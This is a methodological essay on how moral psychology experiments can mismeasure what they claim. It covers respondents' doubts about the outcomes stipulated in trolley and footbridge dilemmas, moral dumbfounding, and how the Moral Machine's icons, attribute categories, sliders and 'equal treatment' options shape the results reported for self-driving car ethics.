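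It is less clear how much these beliefs influence what people do. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, tested the assumption with many names and detailed public records, and concluded that using such names was justified. Landgrave and Weller, in *Do Name-based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, combined a survey about twelve men's names with an experiment on US state legislators. They found, by contrast, that the names changed how people perceived a man's class and whether they took him for a migrant, and that low perceived status was related to how often legislators replied.

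These results may be compatible. People will guess someone's class when a survey asks them to, but an employer skimming a pile of résumés may never think about it, as Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge. An employer also sees the applicant's education and work history, so she has less need to guess than a legislator reading an email from a stranger. Most moral dilemmas give respondents even less information than an email does.

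### When the inferences belong to the label

Some researchers do not regard these inferences as a flaw. Crabtree and colleagues describe, without fully endorsing, the view that a name's link to class is "a feature, not a bug". If employers turn down Latoya partly because they assume she is poor, that assumption is one of the ways racial discrimination works. Holding perceived class fixed would remove part of what the researchers set out to measure.

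It could also leave them with a case that has little to do with real life. Dafoe and colleagues looked for an accident that would vary race and nothing else. They considered describing a welfare applicant with a rare mutation that made her skin slightly darker or lighter than her identical twin's. They decided the results would reveal little about racial discrimination in America, because nobody there encounters race in that form.

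This defence works when researchers want to measure how people react to a description as they would encounter it in real life. Latoya loses the job whether the employer was thinking about her race, her class or both, so an audit that counts callbacks measures the disadvantage correctly. Li and Gulotty take the same view of experiments that compare campaign leaflets in *Information Exposure and Belief Manipulation in Survey Experiments*.

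The defence fails when the aim is to weigh one attribute. DeSante wanted to know why people treat black applicants worse, and he can't learn that from a total effect that mixes hostility with assumptions about childhood and family size. The problem remains even though the assumptions are realistic and an experiment without them would be strange. At most, these facts show that the question is hard to answer with a short description. If so, the researcher should draw a narrower conclusion.

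Even for the first aim, participants have to encounter the label much as they would in real life. Names on job applications meet this condition unusually well, since real employers see them too. Moral dilemmas seldom meet it, because outside an experiment hardly anyone has to decide whether a stranger lives when all they know is that he is "an executive". A bystander would see his face and apparent age, and a doctor would have his medical records. Respondents fill these gaps with inferences that better information would often have corrected, so designers can't defend the inferences by saying that people would make them in real life too.

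A designer who wants to isolate status could tell respondents that two clerks were equally good at their jobs and that their firm drew lots to decide which of them would become an executive. Respondents would then have little reason to think the executive is cleverer, healthier or more likely to have children than the other clerk. But those who would have spared him because they think success deserves a reward would lose that reason too, since he did nothing to earn the promotion. Whether the lottery improves the experiment depends on whether the designer counts earned success as part of status, which the label "executive" leaves open.

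## Do people believe what a dilemma tells them will happen?

The footbridge case is a version of the trolley puzzle in which a bystander can save five railway workers only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. If the bystander pushes him, the man will die and the five will live. Most people say it is wrong to push him, although most approve of diverting the trolley towards one person in the original version, the switch case. Psychologists usually score killing one as utilitarian, meaning it aims at the best overall outcome, and refusing as deontological, meaning it follows a duty, such as the duty not to kill.

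This scoring assumes that respondents believe the stipulation that one death will save five people. But a trolley is much heavier than a man, even a large one, and might not stop when it hits him. A respondent who thinks so may refuse to push him because she expects that pushing him would result in six deaths instead of five.

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tried to make the rescue more believable. They gave the man a large, heavy backpack, and explained that the bystander was too light to stop the trolley himself and had no time to remove the backpack. They also admitted that the story might be unrealistic and asked people to suspend disbelief. Only 31 of 664 people said they had been unable or unwilling to do so, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

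Greene and his co-authors suspected that other respondents had doubts without realising it, which they called unconscious realism. After people had judged the act, they estimated how likely it was that things would turn out as described, better, or worse. Those who thought a worse outcome more likely rated the act as less acceptable. The main result held when the analysis accounted for these expectations. People still rated it 0.40 standard deviations less acceptable to push the man with a pole than to drop him through a trapdoor with a switch. So doubt about the rescue seems to affect judgements of the footbridge case, but it doesn't explain why people object to pushing in particular. Greene and colleagues add that respondents may have adjusted their expectations to justify a judgement they had already made.

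### How sure respondents are

In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people about 18 well-known dilemmas, each adapted so that killing one person would save five. After each choice, respondents estimated how likely the five were to survive if the one was killed, and how likely they were to die otherwise. Respondents also gave corresponding estimates for the one person.

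In the footbridge case, respondents put the chance that pushing the man would save the five at 68.5% on average, and only 10.7% were certain it would. More of them, 45.2%, were certain that the man would die if pushed. Across all the dilemmas, respondents were certain of the sacrificed person's death in 37.8% of cases and of the rescue in only 13.6%.

In the 2009 experiment, about one person in twenty admitted to not suspending disbelief. Here, about nine in ten were less than certain that pushing the man would work. The samples and questions differed, but asking people whether they went along with a story seems to miss most of their doubt. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) found, in seven studies with 968 participants, that people substituted their own estimates even when told explicitly that an action would have a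 particular result. These estimates influenced their moral judgements.

Some of this apparent disbelief may come from how people read the word "will". Shou and colleagues cite research suggesting that many people use "will" for what they expect rather than for what is certain, as when someone says that a battery will last an hour and a half. A respondent who reads "the five workers will survive" this way and puts their chances at 80% believes the statement as they understand it, even though the scenario's designers meant that survival was certain.

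To test this, the researchers gave 272 other people eight of the dilemmas. About half read that the outcomes "will" happen, and the others read that each had a "100% chance" of happening. People who saw the percentages chose killing more often. The share rose from 36% to 43% in the footbridge case, where a majority still rejected pushing the man, and from 53% to 67% in another dilemma, called "Burning". It isn't certain why the wording matters, because the researchers did not ask these respondents how likely they thought the outcomes were. The researchers acknowledge that numbers may simply encourage people to calculate.

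### When refusing to kill saves more lives

A respondent who doubts the stated outcomes can be misclassified. Suppose she cares only about minimising deaths, and is sure that the man will die if pushed and be safe otherwise. Let p be her estimate of the probability that pushing him saves the five, and q her estimate of the probability that the five die if nobody pushes him. She expects 1 + 5 × (1 − p) deaths if he is pushed and 5 × q deaths if he is not, so pushing him reduces the deaths she expects only if p + q is greater than 1.2.

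| What she believes | p | q | Expected deaths if pushed | Expected deaths if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the scenario says | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| The trolley may not stop | 50% | 100% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| The trolley will almost certainly not stop | 10% | 100% | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| The trolley may not stop, and the workers may jump clear | 50% | 60% | 3.5 | 3.0 |

In the last two rows she refuses to push because refusing saves more lives, but the analyst records her as rejecting utilitarian reasoning. If she doubts only that the rescue will work, her doubt has to be extreme, since she should still push if she gives it more than a 20% chance. Moderate doubts are enough if she also doubts that the five are in danger.

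Beliefs like these are common in at least one dilemma. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) compared two scenarios. In one, a truck driver can either hit a car with five people in it or swerve into a bystander. In the other, a gangster threatens to shoot five hostages unless the respondent pushes an innocent companion off a cliff. In the second experiment, 401 people were told explicitly that the five "will not die" if the respondent kills the one. The fitted results imply that respondents put the chance of the five surviving in that case at about 74% in the truck scenario but only about 40% in the hostage scenario. Respondents had good reason to be sceptical in the hostage scenario, because the gangster may not keep his word.

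Multiplying the average estimates gives a rough number of deaths people expected. In the truck scenario, they expected about 2.1 deaths if the driver swerved and 4.1 if he did not. In the hostage scenario, they expected about 3.9 deaths if they pushed James and 4.0 if they refused. Among people who had to choose between the two options, 73% favoured killing in the truck scenario and 41% in the hostage scenario. Since people expected killing James to save hardly anyone on average, many of those who refused must have believed that refusing would save more lives. A researcher who took the stipulations at face value would instead conclude that people abandon utilitarian reasoning when they have to kill with their own hands.

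Shou and Song calculated expected values and drew a different conclusion, reporting that almost everyone, including those who refused to kill, expected killing to have the better outcome. However, their printed formula subtracts the lives of people who survive contrary to the scenario, when it should add them. Someone who gave all four outcomes a 50% probability should expect three deaths whether or not she kills, yet the printed formula gives killing an advantage of four lives. This may only be a misprint, but until someone recalculates the figures, they are weak evidence that people who refused to kill believed more people would die as a result.

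In the footbridge case, the average estimates in the 2020 study imply 2.4 deaths if the man is pushed and 3.9 if he is not, so pushing him would save about 1.4 lives. Only 24% of respondents chose to push him. In "Bikers", where nobody has to use force on the victim, killing would also save about 1.4 lives, and 51% chose it. If respondents had only been counting expected lives, they should have answered both dilemmas in much the same way. Some of those who refused to push no doubt thought that refusing would save more lives, but the difference between the two cases must come largely from something else.

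### Does doubt change the choice?

The 2020 study found a strong association between beliefs and choices. The odds that a respondent chose to kill were about twice as high when her estimate of the chance that the rescue would work was one standard deviation higher, and about 2.5 times as high when her estimate of the chance that the five would otherwise die was higher by the same amount. After the analysis adjusted for all four estimates, the odds were still about 3.5 times as high in dilemmas without direct physical force as in those with it.

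As the 2009 paper warned, people could produce an association like this by adjusting their estimates to fit their choices. To check for this, Shou and Song asked some people for their probability estimates before the moral question and others afterwards, and the order made no noticeable difference. They also gave some people a harmless third option, such as braking without hitting anyone. About nine in ten of these people took it, so they had no choice between killing and not killing to justify, but their estimates for the original two options were much like everyone else's. These results make deliberate self-justification an unlikely explanation, but people who find an act repugnant may still be inclined to think it won't work.

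*When skeptical, stick with the norm* (2019) reports two experiments, with 417 people, that tested whether a dilemma's plausibility affects moral judgements. The researchers wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, keeping the actions and stated consequences the same. The implausible versions produced more deontological judgements. Because only the plausibility changed, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation between estimates and choices. But the researchers had two reasons to expect the effect. People might recalculate the costs and benefits, or they might resent a story that leaves them implausibly few options and refuse to accept its premise. In the second case, we could learn little from a refusal about either the probabilities they assign to the outcomes or their principles.

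Kneer and Hannikainen (2021), in *Trolleys, Triage and Covid-19*, studied dilemmas that people had good reason to find realistic. In one, an oxygen tank is on its way to a coronavirus patient who urgently needs it, and someone must decide whether to redirect it to five equally ill patients at another hospital. Across three studies with 2,298 participants, people supported saving the larger number more often in such cases than in dilemmas with the same structure outside medicine. Their answers to the medical cases did not reflect a general change in moral attitudes since before the pandemic, so Kneer and Hannikainen attribute the difference to realism. They note that people had also made more utilitarian choices in earlier virtual reality experiments, and in one where they expected to harm real mice, than in written dilemmas.

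Realism is a plausible explanation, but hospital cases differ from trolley cases in more than believability. Doctors have to allocate scarce equipment as part of their job, while a bystander on a bridge has no comparable role. A respondent might therefore approve of redirecting the oxygen because she thinks hospitals should have rules for shortages, even if she is no more confident that it will save people than that pushing someone off the bridge would.

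Doubt may also affect choices more than the expected number of deaths would predict. In an earlier experiment that Shou and colleagues describe, respondents read that the one person would certainly die if they chose to kill. Most of those who at first chose to kill changed their minds as soon as the chance that the five would otherwise die fell below 100%. Some preferred a 50% chance of five deaths, which is 2.5 deaths on average, to one certain death. They were not minimising expected deaths, but they weren't following a simple rule against killing either, because they had been willing to kill when both outcomes were certain. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment*, reached a compatible conclusion from six studies of the numbers and probabilities in such dilemmas. They found that people are not consequentialists but do respond to expected value.

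Many answers therefore can't be sorted into the two usual categories. When 24% of respondents choose to push the man, the other 76% will include people who think pushing is wrong whatever happens, people who think it won't work, and people who would accept it only if they were much surer of the result. Comparing two dilemmas doesn't solve the problem if people also find one of them harder to believe. Ryazanov and colleagues warn that even a feature such as intention, which researchers have treated as morally important in itself, may affect answers partly by changing how likely people think the outcomes are.

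### Acts that are supposed to be harmless

A similar dispute concerns moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn an act but cannot give a reason. The best-known example is a story by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt about Julie and Mark, a sister and brother who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many people say this is wrong because it could lead to a disabled child or damage the relationship. When an interviewer reminds them that neither happened, they run out of reasons but don't change their verdict. Psychologists have taken this as evidence that people make moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards.

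That conclusion depends on respondents accepting that nobody was harmed. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, asked respondents whether they accepted this, and many did not. Whatever the story says, they might reasonably doubt that siblings could do what Julie and Mark did without regretting it later. A respondent who doubts this still has a reason for her judgement, even though the interviewer has ruled it out by stipulation. Once the researchers excluded people who believed in some harm, or who thought the act broke a moral rule that needs no further justification, little dumbfounding remained.

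McHugh and colleagues (2020) reply in *Reasons or Rationalizations* that agreeing with a reason when a researcher suggests it does not show that the reason produced the judgement. They argue that respondents should also mention the reason unprompted and apply it consistently in other situations. Few respondents did all three when the reason was harm, and under these stricter criteria the researchers again found evidence of dumbfounding.

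Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. If a respondent expresses doubt only when asked, she may have invented it on the spot, so Royzman and colleagues' method probably removes too many people. But she may have had the doubt all along and not thought to mention it, especially if the interviewer had just told her there was no harm. The stricter criteria would then wrongly count her as dumbfounded. The trolley researchers' check with a harmless third option suggests that people can hold such doubts even when they have nothing to justify, though this may not carry over to incest.

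### Trains that could stop, and people who should not be there

Most of these studies ask respondents to express their doubts as a number. An online survey on robot ethics by researchers in Canada instead let respondents write their own reasons or vote for other people's. One question described a driverless train heading for five people that could turn onto a track with one. Many respondents chose "neutral", and 37% said that the train should turn, compared with 90% in an earlier study of the version with a human decision-maker.

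Their reasons explain part of the difference. In some of the most popular answers, respondents assumed that the train could stop or that somebody should have designed it to. The people who voted for these answers had not weighed one life against five, because they had not accepted that anyone needed to die. Others blamed the people on the tracks for being there. The scenario didn't mention how those people got there, so these respondents were adding an inference about fault rather than disbelieving something they had been told. That inference also changes what their answers mean. One respondent said the train should turn and another said it should not, but both might have been trying to protect whoever was innocent and disagreed only about who that was.

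Misreadings can also make people look more utilitarian than they are. When a student in the same research group used the standard human version of the switch case, 36 of the 73 votes for diverting the trolley went to a reason that assumed this would avoid the problem altogether. An analyst who saw only the choice to divert, and not the reasons, would have counted these respondents as willing to sacrifice one person for five.

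People did not blame the victims in the human version, which might suggest that they look for someone to blame when a machine makes the decision. The researchers then described an accident in which a driverless car killed a child, and popular answers blamed the parents, the child or the manufacturer. But the researchers asked directly about responsibility, and the groups who answered were small. The comparison between the driverless train and the human version is also weak because it involved different surveys and different people. Respondents could see earlier answers, so reasons that appeared early may have received extra votes. The survey shows that such readings occur but does not measure how common they are.

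The problem of certainty is harder in dilemmas about self-driving cars, because respondents have good reason to doubt that real cars would behave as stipulated. The Moral Machine's scenarios assume that the car recognises everyone correctly and that it is certain who will live and who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable. Someone thinking of real roads might prefer the car to stay in its lane because she doubts that it can tell who is in front of it or that swerving will save anyone. Her answer is useful to a regulator who wants to know how people would like uncertain machines to behave, but much less useful for finding out whose life she would save if she were sure of the consequences.

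## What did the characters and categories of the Moral Machine measure?

The Moral Machine showed users small drawings of people, and the researchers later grouped the drawings into categories such as fitness and social status. Even users who accepted that the car recognised everyone correctly had to work out for themselves who each drawing represented. What the published figures measure therefore depends on how users interpreted the drawings and how the researchers grouped them.

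### Pictures with an optional description

The site opened in June 2016. Each screen showed two possible outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, with the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In each outcome the car killed one group of one to five characters and spared another. Awad and colleagues drew these groups from 20 characters: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man, an elderly woman, a large man, a large woman, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog, a cat, and male and female versions of an executive, an athlete and a doctor.

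Each session had 13 scenarios, with two focused on each of six attributes (species, social value, gender, age, fitness and the number of lives) and one that was completely random. Scenarios also varied in whether the car had to swerve to save a given group, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A single choice is therefore hard to interpret. In one of the researchers' examples, the car will kill a female doctor who is crossing against the signal unless it swerves and kills a male doctor who is crossing with it. A user who lets the car go straight may want to save men, reward people who obey the law or avoid interfering. Separating these motives requires averaging over many scenarios.

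Users saw the characters' names only if they clicked a button marked "see description", which opened a text listing the characters and what would happen to them. The researchers hid this text by default to reduce the mental effort of answering. Relying on pictures also made the site less dependent on text, which mattered because it ran in ten languages. When Awad and colleagues analyzed only the answers of users who had not opened the description, countries still fell into essentially the same three clusters.

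The drawback is that people may not recognise the pictures. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and give the female doctor as an example. They report no test in which users said what each icon showed, but they did compare answers from users who had seen the description with answers from users who had not. All nine effects pointed in the same direction in both groups and were larger among users who had seen the description. They conclude that unclear pictures did not exaggerate the main results and may have made them too small. This is plausible, because users who can't tell an executive from any other man can't favour him for being an executive, so their choices pull the average effect towards zero.

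Users chose whether to click, which weakens the comparison because those who did may have been more careful or more interested in who the characters were. The description also gave little beyond the character's name. A user could learn from it that a figure was a "large man", but not that the designers were using him to represent poor fitness. So the button could help users who hadn't recognised an icon, but not those who recognised it and took it to represent something the designers hadn't intended.

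### From characters to categories

For age, fitness and social value, the designers sorted characters into three levels and paired characters from different levels. A plain man and woman always made up the middle level. In the age scenarios, the levels were boys and girls, plain adults, and elderly people, so the plain man was the older party when paired with a boy and the younger party when paired with an elderly man. The researchers call the result "sparing the young", but they note that "young" can be taken to mean "younger".

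Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the AMCEs for all nine attributes.

| Attribute | Who faced whom | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Human characters against dogs and cats | 0.58 |
| Number of lives | A group against the same group with extra characters | 0.51 |
| Age | Children, plain adults and elderly people, the younger against the older | 0.49 |
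| Law | Pedestrians crossing legally against those crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Social status | Executives against homeless people | 0.35 |
| Fitness | Athletes, plain adults and large people, the fitter against the less fit | 0.16 |
| Gender | Seven female characters against their male counterparts | 0.12 |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians against passengers | 0.10 |
| Intervention | Staying on course against swerving | 0.06 |

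In the age scenarios one side was always younger than the other, so an AMCE of 0.49 means that users spared the younger side about 75% of the time and the older side about 25%. The standard error is only 0.0008, so the estimate is statistically very precise. But it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from favouring children over adults and how much from favouring adults over the elderly.

In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed that self-driving cars should make no distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warn that any government following this rule will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. The pooled figure for age is weak support for a claim about children, because it includes pairs without any children. The researchers' results for individual characters are more relevant. They took the random scenarios in which one character stood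 alone on one side, and compared each character with a plain adult in the same position. Users spared a girl 15 percentage points more often than an adult. They spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and spared the elderly man and woman less often than the homeless person. Users therefore seem to have both favoured children and disfavoured the old.

Fitness has the same three-level structure, with large people at the bottom and athletes at the top. Its AMCE of 0.16 means that users spared the fitter side about 58% of the time. But "large" refers to body size, whereas "athlete" refers to what someone does and may suggest youth, discipline or fame. A user may spare an athlete over a plain man out of admiration for achievement, or a plain man over a large man out of dislike for fat people, without thinking about fitness in either case. A user who takes the large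 man to be tall and strong might see no difference in fitness between him and the plain man. The researchers also vary their terms, contrasting "the fit" with "the large" in their chart and athletes with "overweight persons" in their text.

### From social value to social status

When the researchers built the site, they called the category that became social status "social value". They assigned low social value to the homeless person and the criminal, treated the plain man and woman as neutral, and assigned high social value to the pregnant woman, the doctors and the executives. In a footnote, Awad and colleagues explain that they meant how these characters are widely perceived, and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

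The characters within a level have little in common. Pregnancy does not give a woman higher social status, and a user who spares a pregnant woman may be counting two lives. A user may spare a doctor because doctors can save other people. Users may see a criminal as dangerous, or think he has given up some of his claim to protection. Someone could act on all of these considerations without caring about anyone's position in society.

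The way the site combined characters made the measure of social value even less clear. For a scenario, it drew up to five pairs of characters and put the member with lower social value from each pair on the same side. The possible pairs the researchers give include a criminal with a man, a woman with a male doctor, and a homeless person with a female executive. If all three came up together, one side would contain a criminal, a woman and a homeless person, and the other a man, a male doctor and a female executive. The character labelled only as a woman would count towards low social value and the one labelled only as a man towards high social value, though the designers had put both in the middle.

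For the article, the researchers narrowed the comparison to executives against homeless people, "for a cleaner focus on social status". The AMCE of 0.35 means that users spared the higher-status side about two-thirds of the time. Criminals, pregnant women and doctors all belonged to the social value category in the design, although the article says that they were not linked to any of the nine attributes and mostly served to make the scenarios less repetitive. That description is true of the published analysis.

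Dropping pregnancy and crime was an improvement, although it is not entirely clear which scenarios remained. The researchers say in one passage of the supplement that they compared only homeless people with executives, and in another that they excluded scenarios with a doctor, a pregnant woman or a criminal. The second rule alone would keep scenarios with the plain man and woman, so the figure might also reflect choices between a plain woman and a homeless person. Someone who spares the plain woman may be reacting to homelessness and have no particular view about executives.

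Awad and colleagues also report that restoring the excluded scenarios "yields a similar result and effect size". This is a good answer to the suspicion that they picked the characters to get a particular number, but it doesn't help much in interpreting that number. If a category that includes pregnancy, medicine and crime produces about the same effect as one restricted to executives and homeless people, the size of the effect doesn't show that status is responsible for it.

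The results for individual characters suggest that other considerations influenced users' choices. Users spared a lone dog more often than a lone criminal. They spared both doctors more often than both executives, and the male executive less often than either athlete. Doctors also have high status, so these results do not rule out an effect of status, but they are what we would expect if users cared about how useful someone is to others. Even a direct comparison of an executive with a homeless person is hard to interpret, because the two differ in income and housing and, in many users' minds, probably in health, age and family responsibilities.

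These inferences may also differ between countries. Across 98 countries, the preference for sparing high-status characters was stronger where incomes were more unequal (a rank correlation of 0.41). Awad and colleagues suggest that living with inequality may affect moral preferences, or that a country's egalitarian norms may influence both its incomes and its users' choices. They also note that well-off people may have been overrepresented among users, especially in unequal countries. Another possibility is that users in more unequal countries picture a wider gap between the same two icons. A Brazilian user and a Danish user could then attach the same importance to status and still choose differently.

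### What "treat equally" left out

The scenarios gave users no direct way to say that an attribute should not count, which was Bigman and Gray's central criticism. In their main study, 2,352 people in the United States and Britain answered a separate question about each attribute. About half could only choose which group a self-driving car should kill, while the others could also choose to have the car treat the lives of both groups equally.

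The option to treat both groups equally changed the results. When people had to choose between women and men, 87.7% would save women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when they could. For age, 96.1% would save children over elderly people when forced to choose. When equal treatment was available, 77.3% chose it and 22.2% still favored children. Bigman and Gray concluded that the Moral Machine had produced a preference for inequality by giving people no alternative.

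In their 2020 reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. The first two stated who would die, as in "Kill children and save elderly people". The third was to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally", which left out the word "kill". The car would still kill somebody, so the third option could just as accurately have been worded "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much less attractive. A respondent might even have thought that nobody would die under the third option. This misreading could account for many of the equality answers, since about nine in ten people in Shou and Song's dilemmas took a harmless way out when the researchers offered one.

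Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this problem in a second study of 843 Americans. Its third option had the car decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Most people still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%), status (84.7%) and age (61.1%). But Awad and colleagues point out that on half of the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the main study. Some of this drop may have causes other than the wording, because people were not randomly assigned to one wording or the other. The main study used samples designed to resemble the populations of two countries, while the second recruited Americans from Mechanical Turk.

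The question about numbers gave the oddest result. In the main study, 39.7% of respondents who could choose equal treatment did so when the choice was between saving more people and saving fewer. Someone who gives every life equal weight would normally save the larger group instead. These respondents may have thought that each group deserved the same chance, that nobody would die, or that a machine should not be counting lives. With the second wording, the figure fell to 17.9%, so many of them probably had no settled objection to saving more lives.

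### How many users can have ignored age?

Awad and colleagues also argue that users who opposed discrimination by age could have expressed this by ignoring age in their choices, for example by always letting the car go straight. If millions of users had done this, the AMCE for age would have been close to zero.

A choice made without regard to age contributes nothing to the AMCE on average, and one made to favour the younger side contributes 1. An AMCE of 0.49 for age therefore implies that at most 51% of choices ignored age, and fewer if some users favoured the old. The same calculation gives the limits for the other personal features.

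| Attribute | Largest share of Moral Machine choices that can have ignored it | People who wanted cars to ignore it, Bigman and Gray's second study |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 51% | 61.1% |
| Social status | 65% | 84.7% |
| Fitness | 84% | 88.8% |
| Gender | 88% | 92.6% |

In all four cases, the share of people who wanted cars to ignore the feature is larger than the largest possible share of choices in which people ignored it. The two samples were very different, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people want cars to ignore a feature that they consider themselves when they must choose between two characters.

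The survey asked how to program every car, and someone who would save the executive in a particular accident can consistently and reasonably object to a rule that ranks citizens by status. Bigman and Gray make a similar point with race. If the site had forced users to choose between black and white people, their combined choices might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that they wanted racist cars. The disagreement is partly about whether a regulator should care about whom people would save in a particular accident or how they want every car programmed, and counting answers can't settle that.

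### Sliders that did not start in the middle

After making their 13 choices, users could adjust sliders, which offered a way to ask about equality without using the words "kill" or "equally". The age slider, for example, ran from a baby to an elderly person, and users who thought age should not matter could put it in the middle. Awad and colleagues analysed the answers of the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, more than 99% of those who saw the sliders.

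The preferences for saving humans, more lives, the young and the law-abiding were strong on the sliders too. The scenarios had shown only weak preferences on fitness, gender, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, and the most common slider position for each of these was the middle. Social status was the only attribute with a clear gap between sliders and choices.

The sliders were not an independent test of the original results, which they appear to support strongly on everything except status. The site initially set each slider at a rough estimate of the user's preference, calculated from the choices she had just made. If she left it there, it automatically agreed with those choices. The number of users who moved a given slider ranged from 190,862 to 581,496, so about two-thirds of users left the least-used slider unmoved. The pattern was the same when the researchers analysed only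 the users who had moved each slider.

That check does not remove every influence of the slider's starting position. Paulo and colleagues suggest in their 2024 chapter that users may have been reluctant to contradict their earlier choices. Someone who thinks age should not count, but has just been told that she favours the young, might move the slider only part of the way back to neutral. If so, the sliders understate the gaps between what users chose and what they endorsed. The gap for status would then be stronger evidence of a real difference, because it appeared despite this reluctance. The close agreement on age would be weaker evidence that users endorsed their choices.

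The sliders and the scenarios may also have measured different things. The age slider showed a baby, but the scenarios designed to measure age used boys and girls instead. The status scenarios showed particular characters, whereas the status slider covered the attribute in general, so a user who had spared an executive for a reason other than status could move the slider to the middle without contradicting herself.

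### Three ways for a car to be impartial

An engineer still can't tell from a slider set to the middle what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equality" itself is ambiguous. Bigman himself, together with Gray, had brought the word into the debate.

Suppose a car is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by swerving into a man. Treating them equally could mean choosing at random, so that each has a 50% chance of survival. It could mean alternating, so that men and women die equally often over many accidents. Or it could mean ignoring their gender and staying on course, which would kill the woman because she happened to be in the way. She might well object that this rule did not give her an equal chance, since she was certain to die.

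Paulo and colleagues prefer the term "impartiality", following the philosopher Bernard Gert. In Gert's sense, a choice is impartial if certain considerations, here the victims' personal characteristics, do not influence it. Excluding these considerations does not determine what the car should do, so it needs an additional rule. Different impartial rules can have very different consequences. If three people are on one side and one is on the other, choosing at random kills the larger group half the time. If a mother and child are both in front of the car, and swerving left or right would save one of them, staying on course kills both.

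To see whether these differences matter to people, the researchers asked 102 participants about three dilemmas: a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Each dilemma appeared three times, each time with a different impartial rule as the third option. Everyone answered all nine questions.

| Answers compared | Share choosing the impartial option |
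|---|---|
| Third option was inaction | 76.1% |
| Third option was random choice | 67.0% |
| Third option was alternation | 61.1% |
| Man or woman | 89.5% |
| Doctor or homeless person | 73.5% |
| Child or elderly person | 41.2% |
| All nine questions | 68.1% |

Most answers favoured impartiality, which supports the earlier critique of the Moral Machine. But the choice of rule made a difference of 15 percentage points, so at least some people who want equal treatment care about its form. A survey that offers only "equality" groups people who want a coin toss with people who want the car to stay in its lane, although the two policies would kill different people.

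Age was the exception to the general preference for impartiality, since a majority of answers favoured saving the child. In Bigman and Gray's main study, 77.3% of participants had chosen the equality option, as had 61.1% in their second. The share fell each time researchers described more concretely what the car would do. The authors warn that the figures are hard to compare because the questions and samples differed. Even so, a reader could conclude from the first figure alone that people overwhelmingly reject age as a criterion, or from the majority for saving the child that most accept it.

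The study is small, and its design may have exaggerated the differences between the rules. Participants saw very similar questions repeatedly, with a note that the options were not identical and that they should pay careful attention. This could have prompted them to look for a reason to answer differently. Choosing inaction also does not show a commitment to impartiality. A participant may choose it because she does not want the car to kill someone deliberately, as the authors recognise, and she might feel the same way even if the car took everything about the victims into account.

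The status dilemma includes a doctor, a character Awad and colleagues left out of their published comparison. Roughly a quarter of the answers named the doctor or the homeless person as the one to kill. If most of these answers spared the doctor, some participants may have spared her for her patients' sake rather than for her rank. Paulo and colleagues mention a broader idea of impartiality that would allow this, under which only morally relevant differences may count, but they say it is difficult to decide which differences are relevant. A participant who holds this broader view could spare the doctor and consider herself impartial, but the researchers would record her as rejecting impartiality.

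### Drawings and animations

The style of the pictures may also affect how people understand a scenario. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared two styles using similar scenarios. One group of 103 people saw black-and-white schematic drawings, and another 101 people saw coloured 3D animations that they could replay. Both groups also read a short text, then rated from 1 to 5 how relevant considerations such as physical damage or the pedestrian's moral responsibility were to what the car should do.

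The study tested whether participants understood each situation as the designers intended. It did not use the Moral Machine's icons or test whether people could recognise characters. Each situation came in a critical version, where serious harm was likely, and a non-critical one. In one non-critical scenario, an empty car drives down a narrow street with a pedestrian on each pavement, one of them in a wheelchair, and the decision is where to position the car. After each scenario, participants said whether they thought the probability of harm was high.

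| Version | Read as intended, drawings | Read as intended, animations |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 83% | 81% |
| Non-critical | 60% | 50% |

Participants in both groups usually recognised danger when the designers intended it, but they often saw danger where the designers intended none. They did so more often with the animations, perhaps because movement makes a passing car look more threatening. However, participants judged 75% of the animated scenarios relevant to decisions by self-driving cars, compared with 62% of the drawn ones.

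In the non-critical scenarios, people who saw the animations also rated physical damage as more relevant, with an average of 3.77 compared with 3.58 for the drawings. They rated preserving the car as less relevant, at about 3.1 instead of 3.8. Gros and colleagues interpret such differences as a shift towards utilitarian thinking, because the participants emphasised minimising harm more. They say they can't attribute the shift to 3D itself, because the animations also added movement, colour and detail. The two groups took part about a year apart, so they may have differed in other ways.

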